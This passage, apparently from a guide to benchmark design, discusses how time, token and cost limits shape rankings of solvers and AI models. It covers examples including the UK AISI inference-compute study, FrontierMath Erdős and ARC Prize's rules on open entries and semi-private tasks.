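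The winners solved 276 problems in the main track and 300 in the parallel track, and the only qualified solver in the cloud track solved 301. SAtRes calls its own cloud solver the most powerful SAT solver. That is true for someone who can rent 800 cores and wants an answer within minutes, but the totals do not show that its method is better than that of the main-track winner, which was allowed only a small fraction of the processor time.

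Organisers who want to measure total work can count CPU time instead. The *contest rules* of IOI 2026, an international programming contest for school pupils, define a program's running time as the sum over all its threads (parts that run at the same time). Two threads that run side by side for five seconds use ten seconds of the budget, so splitting the work gains nothing. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition, a relative of the SAT Competition, gave most solvers an hour of CPU time but measured its few parallel solvers by elapsed time. CRIL, the French laboratory that provided the machines, points out that an hour on 16 cores comes to 16 hours of CPU time. Parallel solvers therefore need a separate ranking, unless the organisers only want to know which solver finishes first.

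The time limit can also affect the ranking through the scoring rule. The SAT Competition ranks solvers by PAR-2, their average running time with each unsolved problem counted as twice the time limit. In an invented example, solver A solves nine of ten problems in 100 seconds each and never solves the tenth, while solver B solves all ten in 1,000 seconds each. With a limit of 5,000 seconds, B wins with an average of 1,000 seconds to A's 1,090. With a limit of 4,000 seconds, A's average falls to 890 and A wins, although neither program has changed. The PB26 competition, the 2026 round of the Pseudo-Boolean contest, has adopted PAR-2 for its main ranking but keeps its older ranking by number of solved problems as a second one. B would win that second ranking under either limit. Publishing both rankings lets readers see whether the winner depends on the penalty for unsolved problems.

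Limits also change over the years. The SAT Competition's parallel track allowed 5,000 seconds in 2024 but only 1,000 in 2025, on the same type of rented machine. A drop in the number of solved problems between those years would be little evidence that the solvers had got worse. Even an unchanged limit gets looser as processors improve. In 2008, the International Planning Competition's *Submitting your planner* set limits of 30 minutes and 2 GB of memory. The learning track still allowed 30 minutes in 2023, with four times the memory, but a modern core does far more work in that time.

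Jobs running on the same computer share its memory system, so they can slow each other down and distort timings even when each has its own cores. The SAT Competition runs only eight problems at a time on machines with 76 cores. The contest described in *Online Submission and Evaluation System Design for Competition Operations* (Chen, Harabor and colleagues, 2025), for programs that find paths across a grid, goes further by running timed searches one at a time. Entrants may prepare data about a map beforehand, and these jobs run side by side on a separate computer because their exact duration matters little. The contest uses Docker, software that runs a program in a closed-off environment, to limit each program's processors, memory and disk space, and it kills jobs that exceed the time limit.

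Stopping a program suddenly can destroy useful work, so in the 2023 learning track, the International Planning Competition sent each program a signal when its training time ran out. The program then had 60 seconds to save what it had learned before the organisers forced it to stop. Every program got this grace period, so it didn't distort the ranking, though a careful entrant could use the extra minute. The classical track that year applied its limits with a monitoring program called runsolver, which the competition later judged less accurate than the controls built into Linux, but also less work. A small inaccuracy rarely affects the result when the limit is half an hour, but it could when the limit is a fifth of a second.

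### Wall-clock limits for AI agents

*TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) sets wall-clock limits for AI agents that build prediction models from tables of data, for instance to predict which customers will leave a bank. It tests ten open-weight models on four contests from the website Kaggle, with budgets of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds. The limit covers everything from reading the task to writing the final file, including training, but not scoring. If an agent exceeds the limit by more than a small allowance for timing errors, the harness records a timeout, even if the agent has already produced a valid file.

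These rules suit someone who needs a usable result within 20 minutes. But Pinchuk changed the instructions along with the time limit, and the 1,200-second version steers the agent towards XGBoost, a popular method for this kind of data. He acknowledges that a better score at 1,200 seconds could come from the extra time or from the advice. His logs also lack token counts, so a reader cannot work out what each agent would cost to run. Two agents that both finished in ten minutes may have used very different amounts of text.

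His main score uses the median of the first five successful runs at each setting, then takes each model's best result from the three budgets. An agent that often runs out of time can still score well, because timeouts appear only in a separate success rate. For a user with a firm deadline, missing it should count against the main score, as it did in the LLM Efficiency Challenge.

### Limiting training too: the LLM Efficiency Challenge

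This challenge took place in 2023 in connection with NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. It aimed to open work on language models to people without large computers, and it limited both training and evaluation. Entrants took an existing model from an approved list and fine-tuned it (trained it further) for at most 24 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), as Saroufim, Perlitz and colleagues (2025) describe in *NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition*. One track used an Nvidia A100 with 40 GB of memory, and the other used an Nvidia 4090, a cheaper card with 24 GB.

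The memory limit effectively limited model size. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 14 billion parameters takes up 28 GB before it has processed any text. It fits on the A100, but it fits on the 4090 only if the entrant stores the parameters with fewer bits. The approved list also mattered, because companies had already spent far more than 24 GPU-hours training the original models. Without it, an entrant could have brought a privately trained model and presented a day of further training as the whole effort.

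Entrants could also use open data or curate their own with the help of another language model, but they couldn't use data generated by ChatGPT or GPT-4. This leaves a small gap in the training limit, because training on another model's examples gives an entrant some of the benefit of training that the other model's developer paid for.

Evaluation had two stages. In the first, entries had 300 minutes to answer 600 questions from tasks the organisers had published in advance, or 30 seconds per question. In the second, they had 600 minutes to answer 5,000 questions from hidden tasks, or 7.2 seconds per question. Any question a model did not reach scored zero. All the top models finished in time, but about 30% of entries did not.

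About 10% of entries ran out of memory while answering. More than half of the Dockerfiles, the recipes for rebuilding an entrant's software environment, failed to build. Most often, entrants had not specified which versions of software libraries they needed, and newer versions had broken their programs. Other recipes referred to files only on the entrant's own computer. Saroufim and colleagues put a good deal of effort into repairs so that they could test the entries. Without those repairs, the contest would have ranked teams partly on how well they packaged their software. Organisers of a new contest can avoid much of this by letting entrants test their package in the official environment before the deadline.

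The organisers' own hardware was also limited. With 225 entries at five hours each, the first stage alone could have taken 1,125 hours of GPU time. To save time, they used fewer questions per task to eliminate the weakest entries, then concentrated on the leading ones. A designer should calculate this total before announcing a limit, because the organisers must supply any extra time they allow entrants.

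To check the training limit, Saroufim and colleagues required the ten best teams in each track to submit all their training code, then ran it themselves. All the reproduced solutions met the limit. Two took about two hours, while most needed 15 to 20. At the rental prices of the time, such a run cost as little as $7 on a 4090 or $20 on an A100. Rerunning the code is about the strongest check on training that a contest can have, and it was affordable only because the limit was one day on a single GPU.

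Scores on the public and hidden tasks were barely correlated, at −0.08 in the 4090 track and 0.18 in the A100 track. Some models that did well on the public tasks did no better than chance on some of the hidden ones. Saroufim and colleagues suspect that entrants had fitted their models too closely to the public tasks, but they allow that the two sets may have tested different skills. Also, only the top ten teams in each track went through to the hidden tasks, and even a real correlation would be hard to detect among so few teams with similar public scores. The hidden tasks counted for two thirds of the final score, and the winners were not the teams with the best public results.

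The winners used standard libraries rather than writing new training software. They spent their effort on choosing data, testing different mixtures of public collections on the published tasks. The 24-hour limit covered the final training run but not the search for a good recipe, so a team with more GPUs could test more recipes before the deadline.

### What happens to the resource without a limit

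Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for contests between programs, shows the same shift on a larger scale. Its contest allowed 200 milliseconds per move after the first and 256 MB of memory, but set no limit on training. The 2022 champion, ByteRL, was trained on an industrial scale. During a game, it runs its trained network once to choose each move, without looking ahead, and needs only about 37 MB of memory. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, argues that ByteRL's main advantage comes from its training, which the rules did not limit.

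Rubin built a rival to ByteRL that relies more on computation during the game. He trained its network with little compute by having it imitate the play of the contest's runner-up. Before each move, the program compares ways to play its whole turn, guesses at the opponent's hidden cards, and picks the plan with the best average result. With identical decks and within the official time limit, it won 51.35% of 10,000 games against ByteRL. Without looking ahead, it won only 26.8%.

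But Rubin's program also benefited because the contest rules didn't specify the hardware. He ran the search on a rented machine with a GPU, which can examine many more positions in 200 milliseconds than an ordinary processor. The program also broke the 256 MB memory limit, peaking at about 0.9 GB and using about 535 MB even without the search. Rubin says it could not have been an official entry. Its narrow win shows that computation during play can make up for a great deal of training, but not that it could have done so within the memory limit.

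The contest is also weak evidence about why ByteRL's developers put so much into training. By Rubin's account, they left search out of the training process because it slowed down the generation of practice games, a reason unrelated to the time limit on moves. The case does show that a time limit alone equalises computation poorly, since one program drew on months of training in its 200 milliseconds while the other used a GPU.

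In the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, the training limits apply to a stated amount of memory and one type of processor core. The *Probabilistic and Reinforcement Learning Track* gave entrants 24 hours for automatic learning after the release of each day's problems, but they used their own computers and reported how many they had. An entrant with 50 machines could do 1,200 machine-hours of training in the time a student with one laptop did 24. Self-reporting lets readers spot such differences afterwards but doesn't remove their effect on the ranking.

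A benchmark of commercial language models can't limit training, because the developers finished it before the test and seldom disclose what it cost. Its ranking will therefore partly reflect how much each developer could afford. This doesn't matter to a buyer, who pays only for the finished model, but a researcher who wants to attribute the result to a training method needs models trained from the same starting point with a known amount of computation, as in the LLM Efficiency Challenge. As a compromise, the SAT Competition gives solvers that an AI system wrote or tuned the same time and memory limits as other solvers but separate prizes, so nobody has to measure the computation used to produce them.

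Without a limit on entries, a team can improve its odds by submitting more of them. Suppose ten equally good teams compete and only luck separates their scores. With one entry each, every team has a 10% chance of winning. If one team enters four variants and their luck is independent, its chance rises to four in 13, or 31%. SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* therefore limits each author to four solvers in the main track, two in the parallel track and one in the cloud. International Planning Competition's *Numeric Tracks*, the rules for part of the 2026 contest, allows two versions of a program per track and requires them to differ in substance, not just in minor settings. The IOI also limits attempts to 50 per task and normally one a minute, since a contestant who could submit endlessly might find the right answer by trial and error.

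No set of rules can limit everything, and each additional limit gives the organisers more to check. The designer should limit the resource that the category is meant to compare and have the harness record the others. A contest over cost per task, for example, would limit the dollars spent and log tokens, minutes and attempts. If the winner took three hours over a task that its users need done in ten minutes, the organisers can see this in the log and add a time limit for the next round.

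## Comparing systems across budgets

The system that leads a ranking at one budget may trail at another, because some systems gain much more from a larger budget than others. In an invented example, two models answer the same 100 questions. Model A writes short answers and seldom needs more than 1,000 tokens, so it gets 45 right with that limit and 50 with a limit of 10,000. Model B works through every problem at length. The lower limit cuts off most of its answers, so it gets only 20 right, but it gets 65 with the higher limit. Model A therefore leads by 25 points at the lower limit and trails by 15 at the higher one.

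*Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) reports such reversals among four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. On each of three reasoning benchmarks, the best model changed as the limit rose from 64 to 4,096 tokens. These models are small by current standards, and 64 tokens is barely enough for a few sentences, so the result doesn't show how often the leading models would change rank at budgets of millions of tokens. The two harnesses that Nolasque and colleagues compared also reversed rank.

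### Drawing and reading a budget curve

A budget curve plots a system's score against the budget it was allowed. One way to draw it is to repeat the whole test at each budget, but it takes less compute to run every task with one large budget and record how much the system had used when it first got the answer right. The score at any smaller budget is the share of runs that had succeeded by that point. Suppose four of five runs succeed, after 20,000, 90,000, 400,000 and 3 million tokens, and the fifth never does. The curve rises to 20% at 20,000 tokens, 40% at 90,000, 60% at 400,000 and 80% at 3 million, and stays flat up to the largest budget tested.

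The horizontal axis should be logarithmic, so that each tenfold increase takes up the same width. On a linear axis that runs to 10 million tokens, everything below 100,000 would be squeezed into the first 1% of the width.

Estimating scores at small budgets from large-budget runs can distort them, because a model with a large budget has less reason to settle on an answer early. The resulting curve also can't fall as the budget grows, because a run counts as a success from its first correct answer onwards, even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one. Designers can check for both problems by rerunning a few systems with one or two smaller budgets enforced and scoring only the final answer.

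Someone choosing a product should compare the systems' scores at the budget they expect to pay for. When score is plotted against tokens used, the horizontal distance between two curves shows how many more tokens one system needs to reach the same score. If A reaches 50% at 100,000 tokens and B reaches it at a million, B needs ten times as many. If a curve is still rising at its right end, the highest measured score is a lower bound on what the system could score with a larger budget.

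### The UK AI Security Institute's study

In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, published budget curves for 12 models in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues wanted to know how often a low score means only that the model ran out of budget. For their main experiment, they ran three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. They added existing AISI data from two cybersecurity tests, one covering ten models and the other five.

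| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical published limit (tokens) | Limit in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (jobs on a computer's command line) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
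| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
| Cyber CTFs (hacking exercises) | 71 | – | 50 million | – |
| The Last Ones (a simulated attack on a company network) | 1, with 32 steps | – | 100 million | – |

The study's limits count input, output and reasoning tokens together. The gain is the difference between the scores at the typical published limit and at the study's limit, averaged over the six models. The figure after the ± appears to be the spread between models. The typical limits for TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are estimates, because other evaluators limit minutes or turns on these benchmarks, and McFadyen and colleagues converted those limits into tokens using their own runs.

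All models in the main experiment used the same simple harness, which replaced older parts of the record with a summary once the record exceeded 130,000 tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, but the harness ended the run if a separate model judged that the last three or more submissions were equivalent. Each model attempted every task five times without feedback and five times with it. Without feedback, the harness confirmed only that it had saved the answer. With feedback, it reported whether the answer was correct (or, for HealthBench, how many points it had earned) and ended the run after the first fully correct answer. The cybersecurity runs all had feedback.

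The usual limits clearly lower scores on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. But the gains from raising them vary across models by nearly as much as the average gain, so the averages describe few of the models well. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. With only 12 tasks, each is worth more than eight points, so the average gain is between one and two tasks per model.

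The gains are hard to compare because the study raised the limits by very different factors: tenfold for FrontierMath, 78-fold for Humanity's Last Exam, and by less than 50% for TerminalBench. Dividing each gain by the base-10 logarithm of its factor gives the average gain per tenfold increase, which is about 12 points for FrontierMath, 9 for TerminalBench, 6 for Humanity's Last Exam, 1 for SWE-Bench Pro and 0.1 for HealthBench. The 1.3-point gain on TerminalBench therefore reflects the small increase in its limit more than it reflects the models, although the figure of 9 is rough because the starting point is estimated.

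McFadyen and colleagues use a similar calculation to judge whether a curve is still rising at its right end:

growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

Growth is the slope of a model's score over the last doubling of the budget, expressed in points per tenfold increase. If a model scores 40% at 5 million tokens and 43% at 10 million, its growth is 3 / log10(2), or about 10 points. A tenfold larger budget would add 10 points only if the curve kept rising at the same rate. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak if it is below 1 point, which corresponds to a rise of about 0.3 points over the last doubling.

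By this measure, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens on TerminalBench, all ten at 50 million on the hacking exercises, and three of five at 100 million on the simulated network attack. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off by 16,000 tokens.

A threshold of 1 point is very low for tests of this size. Each model has 430 runs per condition on TerminalBench, so two late successes put it above the threshold. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs, a single late success amounts to 5.5 points of growth. One model's result on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a larger budget would help. The agreement among all six models on TerminalBench is stronger evidence.

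A budget that is only large enough for easy tasks may also hide much of the progress between generations of models. McFadyen and colleagues analysed six benchmarks task by task. Newer models could solve more of the tasks on all six, and on three the improvement was clearly concentrated on the harder tasks. Newer models also solved the tasks within their reach more reliably on five of the benchmarks, but used fewer output tokens to do so on only four.

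### More submissions, or more runs

Letting models submit more than one answer raised scores on all five main benchmarks. Averaged over the conditions with and without feedback, the gains were 6.4 points on FrontierMath, 10.4 on TerminalBench, 14.2 on HealthBench (on a pass-or-fail version of its score), 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where models gained 25.2 points with it and 9.3 without it. It also clearly helped on SWE-Bench Pro, where the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of feedback.

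These gains are only partly available to real users. A programmer can run tests after each attempt, so feedback on correctness is realistic for coding. People who ask an AI system an expert question usually can't check the answer. Even without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues count a run as correct if any of its answers was right, including answers the model later abandoned. When they instead counted only the first or the last answer, scores without feedback fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

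An evaluator can also divide the same total budget among several independent runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs each a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6%. On SWE-Bench Pro, the score rose only from 67.3% to 70.1%. Splitting didn't help there until the total budget reached about 23 million tokens, because a short run on a software task ends before the model has made meaningful progress. A result of "60% at 5 million tokens" is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluator also reports how many runs the budget was split across and how to tell which run to trust.

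HealthBench had the largest gain from splitting, from 50.1% to 78.4%, but some of that may come from grading errors. The scores given by the language model that graded the answers differed from the consensus of two stronger graders with a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1, and were too high about as often as too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out over many submissions. That is true of an average, but not when the best of ten runs counts, because a single overly generous grade is then enough to pass. The pass mark was 0.38, so if errors were independent and normally distributed, an answer worth 0.20 would pass 23% of the time, and at least one of ten such answers would pass 92% of the time. In practice the errors cluster on particular questions, which reduces the effect. The result for Humanity's Last Exam is more trustworthy,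 since the same grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers on that benchmark.

### A fixed budget for unsolved mathematics

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs AI benchmarks, used a single fixed budget for FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark it released in September 2026. This benchmark is separate from the FrontierMath set in AISI's study. It consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that were still open in August 2026. A system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave each model one attempt per conjecture, which ended when the model had spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none.

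Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and changes to the harness. Over all attempts, Astra settled five conjectures in total.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

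All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Epoch AI excludes the extra successes from the score because the attempts differed in budget, harness and number of tries. A fair comparison with "five out of 68" would require giving another model the same series of attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom chose a fixed budget partly because companies announce the open problems their systems solve but not their failures, so outsiders know neither the success rate nor the cost. A fixed budget lets outsiders calculate both. Two successes in 68 attempts at $300 each come to about $10,000 per solution.

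The $300 limit still strongly affected the result. Astra's official successes cost $218 and $247, so with a $200 limit it would have scored zero like the other four models. A $500 limit would have given it a third success, as a billing mistake showed. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness charged it at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which were about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to between $545 and $572, and one of them disproved conjecture 1 at a cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and removed that success from the score.

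The official run therefore contains a short budget curve, with one conjecture settled by $218, two by $247 and three by $405. Over the last doubling, from about $272 to $545, the score rose from 2.9% to 4.4%. By AISI's measure, that is almost 5 points per tenfold increase in budget, all from a single conjecture. The curve also isn't quite what a real $300 limit would have produced. When Astra had spent $300, the harness reported about $140 left, and Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that Astra might have worked differently if that figure had been correct.

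More money did not help with most of the other conjectures. Epoch AI made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining 63, two to five for each, and solved none. Others have solved some of the conjectures that Epoch AI could not. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by October 29, 2026. Many of those solutions came from a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. Some may reflect a stronger model or a better harness rather than a larger budget.

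### The assumed mix of input and output

Rankings by price also depend on the assumed ratio of input to output tokens. Suppose provider X charges $1 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, while provider Y charges $2 and $4. For a chatbot with three input tokens per output token, a million tokens cost $3.25 from X and $2.50 from Y. For an assistant that searches long documents and has 20 input tokens per output token, they cost $1.43 from X and $2.10 from Y. The two providers cost the same at six input tokens per output token, and X is cheaper above that ratio.

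*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) ranks 78 endpoints for different uses. An endpoint is a model as one provider sells it, with that provider's hardware, settings and prices. The ranking for chat assumes three input tokens per output token, and the ranking for answering questions from retrieved documents assumes 20. Seven of the top ten endpoints for chat are not in the top ten for document questions.

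The change in the token mix can't account for all of this, because Gao and colleagues also change the weights they give to speed, price, quality and reliability. Price counts for 20% of the chat score but 30% of the document score. Their rankings for voice assistants and bulk processing both assume five input tokens per output token, yet share only three of their top ten, the same overlap as between the chat and document rankings. Changing the weights alone can therefore reorder a list just as much. To isolate the effect of the token mix, Gao and colleagues would have to change the mix and keep the weights the same. Buyers can avoid the problem by measuring the token mix in their own logs and calculating the price for that mix.

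### One budget or a whole curve

Testing at a single fixed budget is cheap and easy to understand, and it produces one ranking. It also prevents entrants from climbing that ranking by spending ten times as much per task as their rivals. A curve of score against budget costs as much to produce as its most expensive point. Ten runs of each of AISI's 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks at 30 million tokens could use up to 30 billion tokens per model, or $30,000 at a dollar per million. Most runs stop well before the limit, but the score AISI measured was only 0.3 points higher than with a budget about half as large.

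A fixed budget works well when the intended users have a similar budget. The railway company from the earlier example knows what it can pay per message, so it doesn't need to know how its assistant would perform with a hundred times as much. A smaller trial at several budgets is still worthwhile because it shows whether two products swap ranks near the chosen limit.

Someone assessing risk needs a curve of scores across budgets, because misusers' budgets vary widely. Far more people can spend $50 on breaking into a network than $10,000, so scores at low budgets matter as well as those at high ones. The curve should extend to the largest plausible budget, and if it is still rising there, the assessor should report the final score as a lower bound. A system whose curve has flattened might still get further with a better harness or several parallel runs. In the network attack, Claude Sonnet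 4.5 levelled off at a low score. McFadyen and colleagues think it had reached the limit of its ability, but they tested it with only one kind of harness.

Most benchmarks can combine the two approaches by ranking systems at one budget, announced before the results are known, and publishing the curves beside the ranking. If two curves cross within the range of budgets users are likely to have, the organisers should report which system is better at each budget instead of declaring an overall winner.

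### What to report about a budget

Published results often leave out the information needed to place them on a curve. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources for their seven benchmarks, including papers, developers' announcements and leaderboards. Of these, 42 (69%) gave no token limit, 47 (77%) no time limit, 57 (93%) no turn limit and 57 (93%) no cost limit. The number of submissions per run was missing from 28 (46%), and the number of runs per task from 34 (56%). (Their caption also gives the total as 60, which would change these shares by less than two percentage points.) Some sources may have had no limit to report, since few evaluators cap turns or cost. But readers can't tell whether a limit was absent or just unreported, so a report should state "none" when there was no limit.

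Benchmark reports should name the provider as well as the model. Gao and colleagues found that 19 endpoints for the same open-weight model, gpt-oss-120B, scored between 41.5% and 51.0% on a set of competition mathematics problems.

The share of runs that use up their tokens is also useful to report, because it indicates whether a test at a larger budget would be worth the money. Raising the limit can't do much for a system that stops before reaching it. Without feedback, 34.5% of AISI's TerminalBench runs used up their tokens, while no HealthBench run did.

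The table lists the fields a result should include. The entries on the right are for run D of the railway example, in which the assistant answered 122 of 200 real messages correctly. These entries include further invented details.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Model, provider, harness and settings | model version of 3 May, run by its developer; harness 1.2 with rulebook search and calculator; medium reasoning effort |
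| Main limit and what counts towards it | 8,000 tokens per message, counting everything the model writes, including its reasoning, but not what it reads |
| Other limits | 60 seconds and 20 tool calls per message; no limit on cost |
| What the model knew about the limit | the total at the start, but not how much was left |
| Runs per task and submissions per run | one run, one answer |
| Feedback, and which answer counts | no feedback; the only answer counts |
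| How the runs ended | 187 with an answer, 13 at the token limit |
| Resources used | median of 2,900 tokens written, 14 seconds and $0.02 per message |
| Prices | developer's price list of 1 June, with input and output charged separately |
| Score at several budgets | 52% at 2,000 tokens, 58% at 4,000, 61% at 8,000 |
| Uncertainty | standard error of 3.4 points at 8,000 tokens |
| Growth over the last doubling | 3 points (six messages), or about 10 points per tenfold increase |

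## Separating open from restricted systems and checking entries

What the developer has released determines how much of a result an outsider can check. If the railway company's assistant runs on an open-weight model, anyone with the harness, the messages and suitable hardware can repeat run D. With a closed model, they can repeat it only while the developer still offers that version, and they have to trust the developer about what happens on its servers. Many benchmarks therefore rank open and restricted systems separately, but "open" can mean four different things in their rules.

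| Rule | What the organiser can verify | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|
| The weights (the model's parameters) must be downloadable | that this exact model gives these answers, now or in five years | models sold only through a company's servers |
| The code must be public | how the entry finds its answers, and whether it contains stored solutions | entrants who keep their methods secret |
| Entrants may train only on permitted data | which method learns most from the same data, provided that entrants can prove what they used | nearly all commercial models and most open-weight ones |
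| Entries have no network access during the test | that no task leaves the machine and no outside model or person helps | closed models and systems that search the web |

An entry can satisfy one of these rules and break another. Poetiq published a harness that anyone can inspect, but it calls Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro. The three entries that won ARC Prize's first milestone prize in 2026 have public code and run offline, and ARC Prize (2026) reports that they use the open-weight models Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4. The companies that developed those models have not released the training data. In MLPerf's open division, "open" means only that entrants may change the model. The rule "downloadable weights, no network" is therefore much clearer than "open systems only".

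### ARC Prize's competition and leaderboards

ARC Prize applies different access rules to the same families of puzzles. In its first two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a player sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

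The yearly competition on Kaggle has the strictest rules. Entries run offline, which excludes models that companies offer only through their servers. In 2025, each entry had computing time worth about $50, according to ARC Prize. Its *Leaderboard* lists this as the budget for 120 tasks, or $0.42 a task. In 2026, ARC-AGI-3 entries have one GPU and nine hours (*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, 2026).

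To win a prize, entrants must release their own code and methods under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, such as CC0 or MIT-0. Any third-party software in the entry must have at least an ordinary open-source licence. Since 2025, teams have had to publish their solution before they receive their official score. Otherwise, a team that knew it had missed the prize money would have little reason to share its method.

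The condition has let teams build on earlier entries that might otherwise have stayed closed. NVARC, which won in 2025, built on the 2024 entry by the ARChitects, who came second in 2025 with a new system. In 2026, Nicky Case and Nora Danger combined NVARC's published system with their own program, which uses no neural network.

The Verified leaderboard is mainly for commercial models. ARC Prize runs the tests itself, calls the models through their developers' servers, and may spend up to $10,000 on a run, 200 times the competition's budget. Each score comes from a single run. ARC Prize requires commercial providers to have a gross revenue of more than $10 million a month, reasoning that customers will then push them to build models that work well in general. This may filter out companies that exist mainly to score well on puzzles. But it does little to stop a large company from serving customers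 and also building models to score well on puzzles, and it excludes small providers however good their models are.

ARC Prize has not applied its spending cap consistently. Its policy limits each run on the semi-private tasks to $10,000, yet all 12 of Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3 exceeded that. By ARC Prize's figures, they cost from $17,332 to $49,791, with the most expensive using the Standard harness and no reasoning effort. ARC Prize gave no reason for the exception in its announcement. There may be a good one, since a cap that suits 120 short puzzles could cut off a system playing 55 long games. But a budget rule is only fair if every entrant can use the exception, so organisers should either raise the cap for everyone or state next to the score that they waived it.

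Anyone else can submit a system to the Community leaderboard, where ARC Prize gives it only a light review and by default doesn't verify the score. ARC Prize may select an exceptional entry for verification and a place on the Verified leaderboard. Such an entry may use the internet and commercial models, but it must run in under 12 hours, cost no more than $10,000, and be open source. ARC Prize defines "open source" as publishing the full solution needed to run the model, so downloadable weights alone don't qualify. It reimburses up to $2,500 of the costs for each new high score that it reproduces.

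This arrangement lets an unknown researcher publish a result without waiting for ARC Prize to find the time and money to test it, but readers have to notice which leaderboard a score comes from. ARC Prize tries to help by allowing its badge only next to verified scores.

### Public, semi-private and private tasks

ARC Prize keeps separate tasks for practice. It uses a semi-private set to score commercial models and rank entries during the competition, and a private set to determine the final ranking.

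| Benchmark | Public tasks | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 for training, 400 for evaluation | 100 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 games | 55 games | 55 games |

The ARC-AGI-1 figures come from *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) and the ARC-AGI-3 figures from *Schema* (2026). ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks.

The semi-private set is called that because ARC Prize has to send each task to a company's servers to test its closed model. The company then has the task and the model's answer, which may well be correct. If the company logs them and later includes the logs in its training data, its next model will have been trained on the test tasks, even if nobody at the company intended it. The private set avoids this problem because only a few trusted parties can access it and the competition entries tested on it have no network connection.

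ARC Prize requires the companies it tests to agree not to retain any data. Outsiders can't check that a company has deleted everything, so ARC Prize also releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. It keeps web search off during tests because a search query could reveal a task.

Another safeguard is to compare a system's scores on the public and semi-private tasks. A system fitted to the public tasks should do much worse on unseen tasks. When ARC Prize verifies a submission, it accepts the score only if the two results are close enough.

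| Benchmark | Which set should give the higher score | Largest accepted difference |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | public | 10 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | neither | 3 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | semi-private | 15 points |

The tolerances differ because the public and semi-private sets are about equally hard only in ARC-AGI-2. But the rule ignores the direction of the difference. An ARC-AGI-3 entry with 50% on the public games and 36% on the semi-private ones would pass, although an entry that isn't overfitted should do better on the semi-private games. A stricter limit on drops from public to semi-private scores in ARC-AGI-3 would catch more overfitting without rejecting normal entries.

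The 3-point tolerance for ARC-AGI-2 has the opposite weakness, since it can flag systems that didn't cheat. If a system solves half of all such tasks, the standard error of its score on 120 tasks is about 4.6 points. Assuming the tasks behave like a random sample, its semi-private score would differ from a public score of exactly 50% by more than 3 points about half the time. ARC Prize closely matched the difficulty of the two sets, which makes false alarms less likely but still possible. A four-point difference is a reason to check the code, but it is weak evidence of cheating.

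The same comparison, repeated over time, can reveal leaks, because semi-private scores should rise relative to public ones if semi-private tasks have leaked. ARC Prize says that a narrowing gap can be a warning sign. This is right for ARC-AGI-1, where public scores are normally higher. In ARC-AGI-3 the semi-private scores are already higher, so a leak would widen the gap.

### What the gap between open and commercial scores measures

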